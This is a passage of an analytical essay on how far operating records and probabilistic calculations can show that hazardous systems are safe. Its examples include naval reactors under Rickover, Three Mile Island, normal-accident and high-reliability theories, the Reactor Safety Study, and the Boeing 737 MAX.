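Rickover selected officers himself. Candidates needed a degree with enough mathematics and science, and were interviewed by several of his senior staff and then by him. Other naval officers had pressed him for years to replace the interviews with an academic standard, but he refused because he thought some people with excellent grades could not take charge of a reactor at sea. Enlisted recruits had to pass aptitude tests, and a string of traffic accidents could be enough to keep someone out. In *Statement of Admiral William Houston*,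 Houston (2026) told a Senate subcommittee that, as the programme's current director, he still personally interviews hundreds of officer candidates.

Recruits spent six months learning theory at a school in Florida and then moved to a working reactor on land. There they had to show that they could run the plant in normal operation and in emergencies. They qualified again on board ship, where lessons and drills continued. Rickover's headquarters approved the curriculum, so the engineers responsible for a plant's design also influenced what its operators learned.

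Rickover believed that when several people share responsibility, nobody has it. He therefore held a single position that covered both the Navy's part of the programme and the civilian government's, from research to repairs. Each ship's captain wrote to him regularly about problems with the propulsion plant. He also received formal reports of faults in design, materials, people and procedures, with the correction each one needed. Engineers applied what they learned from one plant to all the others.

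Rickover also set strict requirements for the plant itself. He designed for the worst credible conditions, kept the systems simple, and wanted each plant to withstand expected disturbances without immediate action by the operator. He resisted pressure to save weight. Removing 100 tons of shielding would have made a typical submarine only 2% lighter but increased the crew's radiation exposure tenfold. The operators controlled the plant directly, with little automation, but the design gave them time to think.

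Rickover warned his listeners against copying individual parts of this system. An admiral whose conventional ships kept having engineering trouble had once asked him for just the procedure used to identify faulty equipment. The procedure did not solve the problem, and Rickover thought the admiral had only wanted a checklist.

An inspector could check most of the practices Rickover described, which makes his testimony much stronger evidence than unsupported assurances. But he listed no accident sequences, gave no figures for how often crews failed their drills, and did not say what would count against the claim. He did say that mistakes were inevitable, and that people responsible for a project tend to hope things will work out despite evidence to the contrary. Most of the testimony describes the programme's efforts, so the case for its safety depends heavily on its record.

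### About 7,500 reactor-years

In 1979 Rickover put the total at more than 1,800 reactor-years. By 2009 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the programme jointly with the Navy, was reporting over 5,900 reactor-years and 139 million miles without a reactor accident.

The total has grown since then. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) lists 69 submarines, 12 aircraft carriers and 3 moored training ships in operation at the end of 2025. Each carrier has two reactors, so the fleet has 96 reactors in all. A fleet of that size would have added about 1,600 reactor-years since 2009, for a total of about 7,500. The distance steamed leads to a similar estimate. The American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* puts it at more than 179 million miles, 29% above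 the 2009 figure, and a 29% increase in reactor-years would bring the total to about 7,600.

By the rule of three, 7,500 reactor-years without an accident imply, with 95% confidence, that the accident rate is below about 1 in 2,500 per reactor-year. At that limit, 96 reactors would average one accident every 26 years. In 1979 the limit was higher, at 1 in 600, which would mean an accident every four years among Rickover's 153 reactors. The true rate may be far below these limits, but that judgment relies on the engineering and training as well as the accident count.

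The count was not even strong evidence that the Navy was safer than civilian industry. American nuclear power stations had run for a little over 400 reactor-years when the accident happened, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. If naval and civilian reactors had been equally dangerous, and one serious accident was going to happen somewhere in their combined 2,200 reactor-years, there was an 18% chance that it would happen in a civilian plant. Most statisticians would consider that chance too high to conclude from the count alone that the two groups differed.

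People also choose the naval programme as an example because its record is good. The US Army ran reactors in the same period, and in January 1961 one of them, SL-1 in Idaho, exploded and killed its three operators after one of the men pulled the central control rod too far out. Military discipline was evidently not enough to make a reactor safe if its crew could destroy it with a single movement.

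The Navy's record also depends on what counts as a reactor accident. Two of its nuclear submarines sank with everyone aboard, *Thresher* in April 1963 and *Scorpion* in May 1968. The Navy does not count either loss as a reactor accident, and Mueller and colleagues say the fuel should remain intact on the seabed. But in the Navy's preferred explanation of the *Thresher* loss, a seawater leak disrupted the electrical systems and the reactor shut down, leaving the submarine without the power to drive itself to the surface. Shutting down is the safe response in a power station, but in a submarine deep underwater it may have contributed to the crew's deaths.

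The operator compiles this record itself. The programme's staff wrote both the environmental report and its companion on radiation doses, *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026), and their director approved both. Outsiders have checked part of the record. Rickover said that the NRC independently reviewed the ships' safety, and the Environmental Protection Agency has surveyed American harbours, with results that agreed with the Navy's. A large release of radioactivity in port would therefore be hard to hide, but a damaged core that released nothing would be much easier to conceal, and the Navy does not routinely publish its captains' letters or fault reports.

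The radiation doses are more informative than the accident count in one way, because there is a dose to measure every year. In 2025 the combined dose of everyone the programme monitored was about 2% of the 1966 peak, although the Navy had 17% more nuclear ships in operation. Nobody has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979, against a limit of 5. Carelessness would probably show up in these figures, so they are good evidence that routine discipline has outlasted Rickover. They are weaker evidence of how a crew would cope with an emergency it had never practised. Since the Navy supervised its reactors throughout, its record cannot be used to estimate how dangerous they would be with less capable crews.

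### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island had been in commercial service for only three months when the accident happened. Like the Navy's reactors, it was a pressurised water reactor, which keeps the water around the core under enough pressure to stop it boiling. This hot water passes through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water, and the steam drives the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser keeps the pressure steady. It holds water with steam above it, and a relief valve at the top opens if the pressure gets too high.

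The accident began 36 seconds after four in the morning.

| Time after the pumps stopped | In the plant | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pumps stop feeding water to the steam generators | Alarms begin, more than 100 of them within minutes |
| 8 seconds | The relief valve has opened, and the control rods drop and stop the chain reaction | The crew responds as trained |
| 13 seconds | The relief valve should close but sticks open | A lamp indicates that the valve has received the command to close |
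| 14 seconds | Emergency feedwater pumps are running against closed valves | An operator sees that the pumps are on but misses two warning lights, one of them under a maintenance tag |
| 2 minutes | Pressure falls sharply, and emergency injection starts at about 1,000 gallons a minute | The water level in the pressuriser is rising |
| 4½ minutes | Injection drops below 100 gallons a minute | An operator stops one injection pump and throttles the other |
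| 5½ minutes | Water in the reactor starts to boil | The level keeps rising, and the crew begins draining water |
| 8 minutes | Water reaches the steam generators | An operator finds the closed feedwater valves and opens them |
| 1 h 13 min to 1 h 40 min | Forced circulation through the core stops | The crew shuts down the four main coolant pumps, which are shaking violently |
| 2 h 22 min | The leak stops | The crew closes a backup valve below the relief valve |
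| About 3 h 20 min | Strong injection resumes, but for only 18 minutes | Radiation alarms are sounding |

The stuck valve caused a small leak, and the emergency system could easily have replaced the lost water. In the first 100 minutes, the reactor lost more than a third of its water through the valve and the drain line, about 32,000 gallons, or an average of 320 gallons a minute. The injection pumps had been running at three times that rate before the crew throttled them to less than a third of it. The President's Commission also concluded that full injection would have prevented the core damage even with the valve stuck open.

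The crew did not know that the valve was open. The lamp on the panel depended on the electrical signal to the valve, not the valve's position, so it looked the same whether the valve had closed or jammed open. The temperature in a pipe leading away from the valve was a better clue. One emergency procedure treated 200°F (93°C) there as a sign that the valve was open, and that morning it reached 285°F (141°C). But the plant's staff had tolerated a slight leak from one of the valves for some time, so a high temperature was no longer a useful warning of a large leak. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered readings of about 200°F on ordinary days and attributed the higher one to heat left over from the valve's brief opening.

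The control room made diagnosis harder. Some important indicators were on the back of the panel, several instruments went off their scales, and the alarm printer fell more than an hour behind. Craig Faust, an operator, later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

Later inspections found that about half the core had melted. Even so, very little of the most dangerous material escaped. The Commission estimated that 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine got out, while 7.5 million curies stayed in the reactor's cooling system alone. Supervision had already failed, so people living nearby were protected mainly by the physical barriers around the core.

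### The rule about the pressuriser

Edward Frederick, the operator who cut back the injection, testified that he thought it was excessive and that the plant was about to "go solid". A plant goes solid when the system is completely full of water, with no steam left in the pressuriser. Without the steam cushion, a small change in temperature or a pump starting can cause a surge in pressure that damages pipes. The crew had learned to prevent this almost by reflex.

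The rule made sense in a submarine. Rickover told Congress that naval plants had to withstand far greater shocks than civilian ones and change power much more rapidly. Each change in power makes the water expand or contract, so a ship that manoeuvres hard needs its steam cushion. Naval reactors are also much smaller, so a submarine crew that mistakenly cut back the water would have had far less heat to remove. Just after Unit 2 shut down, it was still producing about 160 megawatts of heat, more than outside estimates of the full power of most American submarine reactors of the time.

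However, the rule works only if the level in the pressuriser shows how much water there is in the rest of the system. At Three Mile Island the two came apart in four steps:

1. The open valve let steam and water escape from the top of the pressuriser, so the pressure fell.
2. At the lower pressure, the hot water around the core began to boil.
3. Steam takes up much more room than water, so the bubbles pushed water out of the reactor and up into the pressuriser.
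4. The level in the pressuriser rose while the total amount of water in the system fell.

The crew should have been able to tell from the high level and low pressure together that the reactor was leaking. But George Kunder, a senior engineer who arrived at about a quarter to five, had never seen that combination, and the crew had never met it in their training simulator. They were applying a sound rule in conditions where it did not hold, and nobody had taught them its limits.

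Metropolitan Edison, which ran the plant, and Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor, had trained the four men for their civilian jobs, and the NRC had licensed them, so the Navy does not deserve all the blame. The President's Commission found this civilian training deficient and some of the plant's emergency procedures inadequate. The procedure for a stuck relief valve omitted the fact that the reactor would keep losing water until someone closed the backup valve. The accident is therefore an imperfect test of whether naval training transfers to a power station, but it does show that experienced reactor operators can lose most of their advantage when the plant, the procedures and the engineers supporting them all change.

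Civilian industry adopted the Navy's reactor more readily than its methods. An article from the Naval Submarine League, an American submariners' association, calls the pressurised water reactor the naval programme's main legacy. The programme's emphasis on standards and quality assurance met more resistance. Rickover's engineers used standards to put what they had learned into practice, while industry tended to see them as a way for the government to control its work. Rickover declined to judge the Three Mile Island accident before all the facts were in and pointed out that civilian plants differed significantly from his own, but he said the facts released by then seemed to reinforce his principles.

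### The warning from Davis-Besse

In September 1977, eighteen months before the accident, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The pressure fell, the pressuriser level rose, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency injection. But the plant was running at only 9% power, so there was much less heat to remove. The crew closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, compared with 142 minutes at Three Mile Island.

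The President's Commission reports that three people saw what this kind of event could lead to. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote in an internal memorandum that if the event had happened at full power, the core would quite possibly, perhaps probably, have been uncovered. An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, worked out how the level could rise while the pressure fell, and sent the analysis to the manufacturer and the NRC. Neither passed a warning on to the companies running the plants.

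Rickover's reporting system existed to prevent this kind of silence. A naval captain whose ship had a similar fault would have been expected to report it, and a single office would have had the knowledge and authority to change every ship's manual. That office might not have recognised the danger, but several people in the civilian industry did, and none of them was in a position to instruct the crews. The Reactor Safety Study, an earlier government assessment of accident risks, had also found that small leaks like this one were much more likely than the large pipe breaks on which regulators concentrated.

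### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a pessimistic conclusion from Three Mile Island in *Normal Accidents* (1984). According to a *Book Review* written for an Ohio university course, Perrow thought accidents were inevitable in systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that separate failures can combine in unexpected ways. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part quickly affects the others, leaving people little time to understand it. These "normal" accidents may still be rare, but Perrow argued that no crew can rule them out, because for some critical period the people in charge cannot understand what is happening.

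Perrow also thought that the organisation faces conflicting demands. Operators of a complex system need freedom to respond to surprises on the spot, but a tightly coupled system needs central control because each operator's actions affect the rest. A manager who strengthens either the operators' freedom or central control weakens the other.

He gave little weight to the industry's good record before 1979. By his count, the industry had about 500 reactor-years of experience, but fewer than 35 came from plants as large as Three Mile Island. Under the rule of three, even 35 accident-free reactor-years would support only a claim that the accident rate was below about 1 in 12 per reactor-year.

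Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts reached a more hopeful view by watching people at work. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) describes flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a short, crowded deck. Many of the sailors are very young and soon move to other postings, yet serious accidents were rare compared with the number of opportunities for them. Rochlin and colleagues attributed this to constant training, to several people watching each critical step, and to changes in who held authority. Rank mattered in routine business, but during flight operations even the most junior sailor on deck could stop the work on seeing a danger. The same organisation was therefore centralised at some times and decentralised at others, which is a direct answer to Perrow's dilemma.

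Later researchers extended this work to air traffic control and nuclear plants, including Diablo Canyon. Their findings are valuable, but carrier crews have an important advantage over reactor operators because they can stop and try again. An officer who dislikes the look of a landing can wave the aircraft off, whereas a reactor's fuel keeps producing heat even after the chain reaction stops. Carrier crews have also learned partly from disasters, such as the 1967 fire on the *Forrestal* that killed 134 people, and learning about reactors that way would do far more harm.

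Three Mile Island is a weaker example of Perrow's theory than it first appears. According to the review of his book, the four main failures all occurred within thirteen seconds, and nobody could reasonably have expected the operators to know about them. That is a fair defence of what the crew did in the first few minutes, but the core was not uncovered until much later, and at least three people had foreseen the decisive mistake. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins therefore argued in 2001 that poor management explains the accident better than complexity does. A defender of Perrow could reply that a large industry generates thousands of warnings and that the important ones stand out only afterwards. That may excuse someone who overlooked a single memorandum, but it is less convincing here because the mistake had already happened in a real plant and engineers in separate organisations had warned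 about it.

### Sagan's test

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. This history seemed to favour the optimists, because the military had spent heavily on backup systems, discipline and training, and there had been no accidental nuclear explosion or accidental war. Sagan reasoned that if Perrow was right, the archives should contain near misses in which the safeguards failed or made matters worse, and he found many.

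The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar base at Thule in Greenland, so that if the radar went silent the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it. In January 1968 the bomber on this duty caught fire and crashed about seven miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the base, commanders could have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same moment, as they would have expected in an attack. The Air Force had added the bomber to make a false alarm less likely, but its crash could have caused one.

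Sagan also found that the military was slow to learn. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading for Florida because a test tape was running just as a satellite came over the horizon. In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on live warning screens as a large Soviet attack. Sagan thought organisations often fail to learn from such events because people who fear blame have reason to play them down. He had expected the evidence to favour the high-reliability view, but concluded that it supported Perrow more.

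La Porte objected that his group had never claimed any organisation could prevent every accident. They had described how certain organisations kept serious failures rare, and did not accept that their account conflicted with Perrow's theory. On this view, the near misses could even count in the military's favour, since somebody or something kept each one from becoming an accident. Perrow welcomed Sagan's findings and thought luck had played a large part.

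What a near miss shows about supervision depends on how it ended. It is evidence that supervision works if trained people noticed the problem and acted in time, but evidence of danger if circumstances happened to be mild. At Thule, the aircraft happened to come down seven miles away. The 1977 event at Davis-Besse was mixed, because the crew found and closed the right valve but had time to do so because the reactor was at low power.

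Davis-Besse also provides a better example of supervision working. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an essay on Thomas Wellock's history of nuclear risk, describes how the plant lost both its main and backup feedwater in June 1985. A dozen pieces of equipment malfunctioned within about twenty minutes, and the relief valve stuck open again. The operators could not restart the pumps from the control room, so two of them ran down to locked rooms in the basement and reset the equipment by hand. Both Perrow and La Porte could cite this incident, Perrow for the malfunctions and La Porte for the operators' response.

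Between 1979 and 1985 the industry had also tried to adopt more of the Navy's system. After Three Mile Island the power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and share reports of faults. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of the nuclear submarine *Nautilus*. According to an Astral Codex Ten essay, the rate of smaller nuclear incidents fell by more than a factor of four after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl because of better risk assessment. Training and reporting also changed over the same years, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

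The naval record supports the high-reliability researchers' main claim, that an organisation can run hazardous machines for decades with very few serious failures. It is weaker evidence that good crews can overcome the conditions Perrow described, because Rickover also made those conditions milder. His plants were simple and did not need instant action, whereas at Three Mile Island the steam generators boiled dry in under two minutes. To judge how much of the Navy's success is due to its crews, an outsider would need to know how often crews have had to rescue a reactor and how close they came to failing. If the Navy has kept that information, it is in the captains' letters and the fault reports.

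## Airliners: calculated reliability, checked by service

The makers of a new airliner must convince a regulator that it will have no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Flying one aircraft for that long would take about 114,000 years, so they calculate the failure rate instead. Airlines then fly hundreds or thousands of near-identical aircraft for decades, and their crashes are public knowledge, so aviation is one of the few industries in which an outsider can compare such a calculation with the actual record.

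### Multiplying small probabilities

Engineers bridge the gap between feasible tests and a billion hours mainly through redundancy, which means fitting more parts than the aircraft needs. Suppose that a system has two identical parts, that either can do the job alone, and that each has a 0.0001 chance of failing on a given flight. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both on the same flight is

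0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001

or 1 in 100 million. By the rule of three, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure to support the figure for one part. To support the figure for the pair directly, they would need about 300 million.

The catch is independence. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, points out that birds fly in flocks, so an aircraft that has just lost one engine to a bird is more likely than usual to lose another. An engine can also explode and damage the rest of the aircraft. Suppose that 1 in 100 failures comes from a shared cause that disables both parts, such as a flock, a fire or a maintenance error. The chance of losing both is then

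(0.01 × 0.0001) + 0.00000001 ≈ 0.000001

or about 1 in a million, which is a hundred times worse. A third identical part would barely help. If failures were independent it would bring the figure down to 1 in a trillion, but a cause that disables all three leaves it at 1 in a million.

To keep the chance of both failing near 1 in 100 million, shared causes must account for no more than about 1 failure in 10,000. To demonstrate that from experience, an engineer would have to examine 30,000 failures and find no shared cause among them, which would take about 150 million flights. Multiplying the two probabilities therefore still requires an enormous amount of evidence, but the need is easier to overlook because it lies in the assumption that the failures are independent.

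### Downer's aviation paradox

Downer thinks the tests behind these calculations are also too uncertain to support them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, requires engine makers to run an engine at full power and fire birds into it from a cannon. Experts still argue about which birds to use, how many, and how fast to fire them. Such doubts hardly matter in most engineering, but even small ones undermine a claim of one failure in a billion hours. Downer's argument implies that regulators can't know such a low failure rate in advance. It also implies that airliners can't achieve one, because designers can't remove a weakness that nobody has foreseen.

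Yet airliners are about as reliable in service as calculated. Downer cites a 1998 estimate that someone who took a random airline flight every day would need 19,000 years to reach an even chance of dying in a crash, which is a risk of about 1 in 10 million per flight. Service records cannot be used to check each billion-hour figure separately, because that would take three billion hours without the failure. But if an aircraft has a hundred potentially catastrophic faults, as the usual reconstruction of the requirement supposes, together they should cause no more than one crash in ten million hours. A popular type can fly the thirty million hours needed to check that total.

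Downer argues that regulators really get their reliability figures from the performance of earlier aircraft, although the paperwork implies that they come from tests and models. Regulators look at that record, judge that the proposed changes will do no harm, and assume that the new aircraft will be about as reliable as the old. This works because manufacturers change very little at a time, a habit Downer calls design stability. For example, electronic flight controls and composite materials promised large savings in weight and fuel, but airliner makers waited to adopt them until air forces had used them for decades.

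Manufacturers also learn from failures. When two de Havilland Comets broke up in the 1950s, investigators found that the corners of their rectangular windows had caused cracks, which pressure tests had not revealed. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since. Many lessons are narrower, such as how metal fatigues around one arrangement of rivets in damp, salty air. Such a lesson is useful only if the next aircraft has the same arrangement, so learning depends on design stability too.

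The supersonic airliner Concorde broke with all this. It had a new wing shape, special alloys to withstand heat, and a nose that moved so that the pilots could see the runway. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in 27 years, with one fatal crash, near Paris in July 2000. Downer calls Concorde an order of magnitude less reliable than conventional airliners. The crash count alone is weaker evidence than this claim suggests, because an aircraft that crashed only once in a million flights would still have about a 5% chance of a crash in its first 50,000. Before the Paris crash, Concorde had no fatal crashes, but by the rule of three that record showed only that the crash rate was below about 1 in 17,000 flights.

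Reactors have neither of aviation's advantages. About 400 were operating in 2011, and Downer calculates that even if all of them had run without accident since the start of the nuclear age, their record would be too short by a factor of ten to confirm the reliability that regulators require. Reactors also vary much more than airliners do, because they differ in coolant and generation and builders adapt each one to its site. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed how different those reactors were from others. Downer replies that, by the same reasoning, years without accidents at one plant are poor evidence about the safety of other plants.

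Nuclear regulators therefore have to derive reliability from tests and models, which aviation regulators only claim to do. Downer expects this to make their figures less accurate and the reactors less reliable. The US Navy applied the lessons from each reactor to all its others, so it may be closer to aviation in this respect than the civilian nuclear industry is.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The best-known attempt to calculate reactor reliability came after some discouraging ones. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two estimates that the US Atomic Energy Commission, the forerunner of the NRC, obtained in the mid-1960s but did not publish. One contractor, working from very little data, concluded that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. The other estimate was between once in 100 million years and once in ten million billion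 years.

In 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try again. The resulting Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also known as WASH-1400, was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear power plant. The analysts started with a mishap, such as a leaking pipe, and followed it forward through an event tree, which branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. To find the chance that a safeguard would fail, they worked backwards through a fault tree to the valves, power supplies and people it depended on. They multiplied the probabilities along each branch and added up the results for the branches that ended in a melted core.

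A small invented example shows the method. A plant has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a leak. The emergency pumps fail to start 1 time in 1,000, and the crew wrongly switches them off 1 time in 50. The core melts in either case, so the yearly chance is

0.01 × (0.001 + 0.02) = 0.00021

or about 1 in 4,800. The crew's mistake accounts for 95% of it. Halving the pumps' failure rate would reduce the total by about 2%, and halving the crew's would reduce it by about 48%.

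Regulators were used to thinking of a meltdown as a one-in-a-million event. Rasmussen's draft of 1974 put the chance at 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year, and the final version put it at about 1 in 20,000. The study gave the final figure a margin of error of a factor of five, or a range from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000.

Fierce criticism of the study led the NRC to appoint a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but concluded that the error bounds were "greatly understated". They could not produce a better margin in the time they had, but they were sure that a factor of five was too small. They also could not tell whether the estimated probability was too high or too low. The study had treated shared causes badly, which probably made reactors look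 safer than they were. It had also made them look more dangerous by giving crews no credit for improvising, as the crew at Browns Ferry in Alabama had done during a fire in 1975. Rasmussen's team had studied only two reactors in detail and then extended the results to 98 others.

The worst calculation that Lewis and colleagues found was of the chance that three neighbouring control rods would fail together. Each rod had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. If the rods were independent, the chance that all three would fail was 1 in a trillion. If 1% of single failures came from a cause that disabled all three, it was 1 in a million. The analysts who made the calculation did not know which figure was right, so they took the square root of the product of the two and got 1 in a billion. The ordinary average is about 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness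 of this procedure "boggles the mind", because the answer depended almost entirely on a choice of average that nobody could justify.

Reactor manufacturers had produced even stranger figures. According to Wellock, General Electric claimed that the chance of the control rods failing to stop a reactor after a routine disturbance was less than 1 in 400 trillion. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the regulator's safety committee, thought the rods would fail about once in 1,000 demands, because he included failures with a shared cause, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect. Such a defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

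In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary, the part most people had read, and accepted that the peer review had been inadequate. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island happened two months later.

The power companies' side thought Lewis and colleagues had been too harsh. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* drew on earlier critiques by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American utilities' research body. The comparison agreed that the study's error bars were far too small, by a factor of 13, but argued that the results were most likely 12 times too pessimistic and at worst less than 4 times too optimistic.

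### Counting melted cores

The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the estimate can be compared with experience. Large reactors melted down at Three Mile Island in 1979, at Chernobyl in 1986 and at Fukushima in 2011, where three units melted after one tsunami. The comparison depends heavily on whether Fukushima counts as one meltdown or three.

| How Fukushima counts | Total | Average rate per reactor-year | 95% range | Chance of a total this high if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 |
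|---|---|---|---|---|
| One accident | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 32,000 | 8% |
| Three melted cores | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 12,000 | 0.4% |

The ranges and percentages assume that events are independent, but the meltdowns at the three Fukushima units were not. The first row is therefore the fairer test of the estimate, although the second gives a better average for how many cores have melted. Adding partial melts at early plants, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, would raise the rate. Downer quotes two estimates made soon after Fukushima, when there was less operating experience to divide by. One is 1 in 3,000, and the other ranges from 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 3,600.

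On this evidence, the Reactor Safety Study was probably too optimistic by a factor of about three to five. Its range barely includes the observed rate, so Lewis and colleagues were right to distrust its precision. But the study was much closer than the one-in-a-million figure it replaced, which was too low by a factor of at least 150. The utilities' view has fared worst. If the true rate were 12 times lower than the study's, or 1 in 240,000, there would probably have been no meltdowns by now.

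The comparison is somewhat unfair to Rasmussen, who studied American plants, not the Soviet design that exploded at Chernobyl. American reactors have had one meltdown in 4,000 to 5,000 reactor-years. At his estimated rate of one per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time was about 20%, so the American record is consistent with his estimate but too short to confirm it.

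### What the calculation is good for

Weinberg defended probabilistic risk assessment as a way to reveal weak points, and the Reactor Safety Study is a good example. Wellock, the NRC's own historian, stresses that the study traced most of the risk to small leaks, human error and shared causes. Lewis and colleagues complained in September 1978 that the NRC was not giving these enough attention in its research or its rules. Six months later, a small leak and a crew's mistake destroyed the core at Three Mile Island. The study also found that a check valve problem was the largest contributor to the risk of a melt in one type of reactor, and the owners of the affected plants had dealt with it by the time of the review.

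An analysis can rank the causes of risk correctly even when its estimate of the total risk is wrong. In the invented plant, an error in the frequency of leaks would change the total but not the order of the two causes. Even if the figure for the crew's mistakes were ten times too high, the crew would still contribute twice as much risk as the pumps. But a ranking cannot include a cause that the analysts left out or dismissed. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that the study had been right to treat fires and earthquakes as negligible.

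Downer and Ramana (2020), in *Empires built on sand*, accept that regulators' own experts often use the method in private to compare designs. They object to the totals, which governments use to decide where to build reactors and how far to plan for evacuation. They argue that for a system with no useful service record, a calculated failure rate is a statement of confidence in the calculation. An expert cannot coherently be 99.9999999% certain that a reactor will not fail while being only 80% certain that this figure is correct.

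Their main example is the AP1000, a reactor made by the American company Westinghouse, which calculated that its core would melt once in 2.4 million reactor-years. If there is a 1% chance that the analysts missed something that makes the true rate 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, that possibility alone adds 1 in a million per reactor-year and raises the total to about 1 in 700,000. For the calculated risk to make up at least half the total, an assessor would have to be at least 99.6% sure that the analysts had missed no problem of this size.

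Downer and Ramana use a dispute inside the NRC to show why such confidence is hard to justify. The AP1000 has an emergency water tank on top of its shield building, the concrete shell around the reactor's steel containment. John Ma, a structural engineer at the NRC, worried that the shell might be too brittle to survive an earthquake or an impact. The type of module planned for about 60% of the wall had failed one of the agreed strength tests, and Westinghouse's facilities could not perform another. The NRC replied that the failed test was not designed for this new kind of structure, and that computer models with cautious margins could replace the missing one. It approved the design over Ma's objections that a new structure was a reason for more caution, and that nobody could know which margins were cautious without understanding how the structure behaved.

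This shows that the figure of 1 in 2.4 million depends on judgments about which informed engineers disagreed, and that the figure doesn't reflect their disagreement. The disagreement doesn't show that the AP1000 is dangerous. Ma might have been wrong, and Downer and Ramana themselves say that the reactor may be safer than its rivals.

Defenders of the method can reply that no engineering analysis is complete. Downer and Ramana cite Lewis and colleagues, who also considered the totals uncertain but drew a more moderate conclusion. Lewis and colleagues agreed that a list of accident sequences can't be complete in the mathematical sense, but said that what matters is reasonable assurance that the omissions are small. They wanted the NRC to use the method more, and faster, wherever the data were adequate. One of them, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with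 high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience had already established.

Von Hippel's doubt seems to set the right limit on how the calculation is used. A regulator can reasonably use the calculation to choose between two cooling systems or decide which valve to replace, but it is a poor reason not to plan for a meltdown. Downer and Ramana propose that governments study the consequences of large accidents as well as their likelihood, which would be sensible even if the official figures were correct.

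### A small change to a familiar aircraft

According to Downer, the Boeing 737 MAX should have been easy to assess. It was the latest version of an aircraft that first flew in 1967, and the FAA approved it in 2017 as a change to an existing design. But on 29 October 2018 Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Airlines had fewer than 400 of the aircraft at the time.

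The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing wanted the aircraft to handle like its predecessors, so it added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Two vanes on the sides of the nose measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them on any one flight. If the measured angle was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS could originally move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees. After test flights, Boeing extended it to lower speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees at a time.

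One faulty sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down in normal flight. The pilots could reverse the movement with a switch on the control column, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS started again five seconds later. They could stop it for good only by cutting the power to the stabiliser's motor.

Boeing classed an unwanted activation as a "major" failure rather than a "catastrophic" one. Under the FAA's guidance, a major failure may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours, which is 10,000 times the limit for a catastrophic one. The lower rating depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within about four seconds, so Boeing was in effect counting the crew as a backup. If the fault occurred once in 100,000 hours and crews failed to deal with it 1 time in 100, it would cause a crash every ten million hours, which is 100 times the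 catastrophic limit. To meet that limit, crews could fail no more than 1 time in 10,000.

### Test pilots and ordinary crews

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, explained in September 2019 how Boeing had tested this assumption. Pilots flew a simulator in which the stabiliser moved as MCAS would have moved it, and they coped. But the testers did not simulate the faulty sensor that would cause such a movement in service, so the pilots did not face the warnings that the same fault would also set off.

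A test pilot in a session like this knows that something is about to go wrong and roughly what it will be. Even so, the assumption did not always hold. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that, in a 2012 simulator session, one Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

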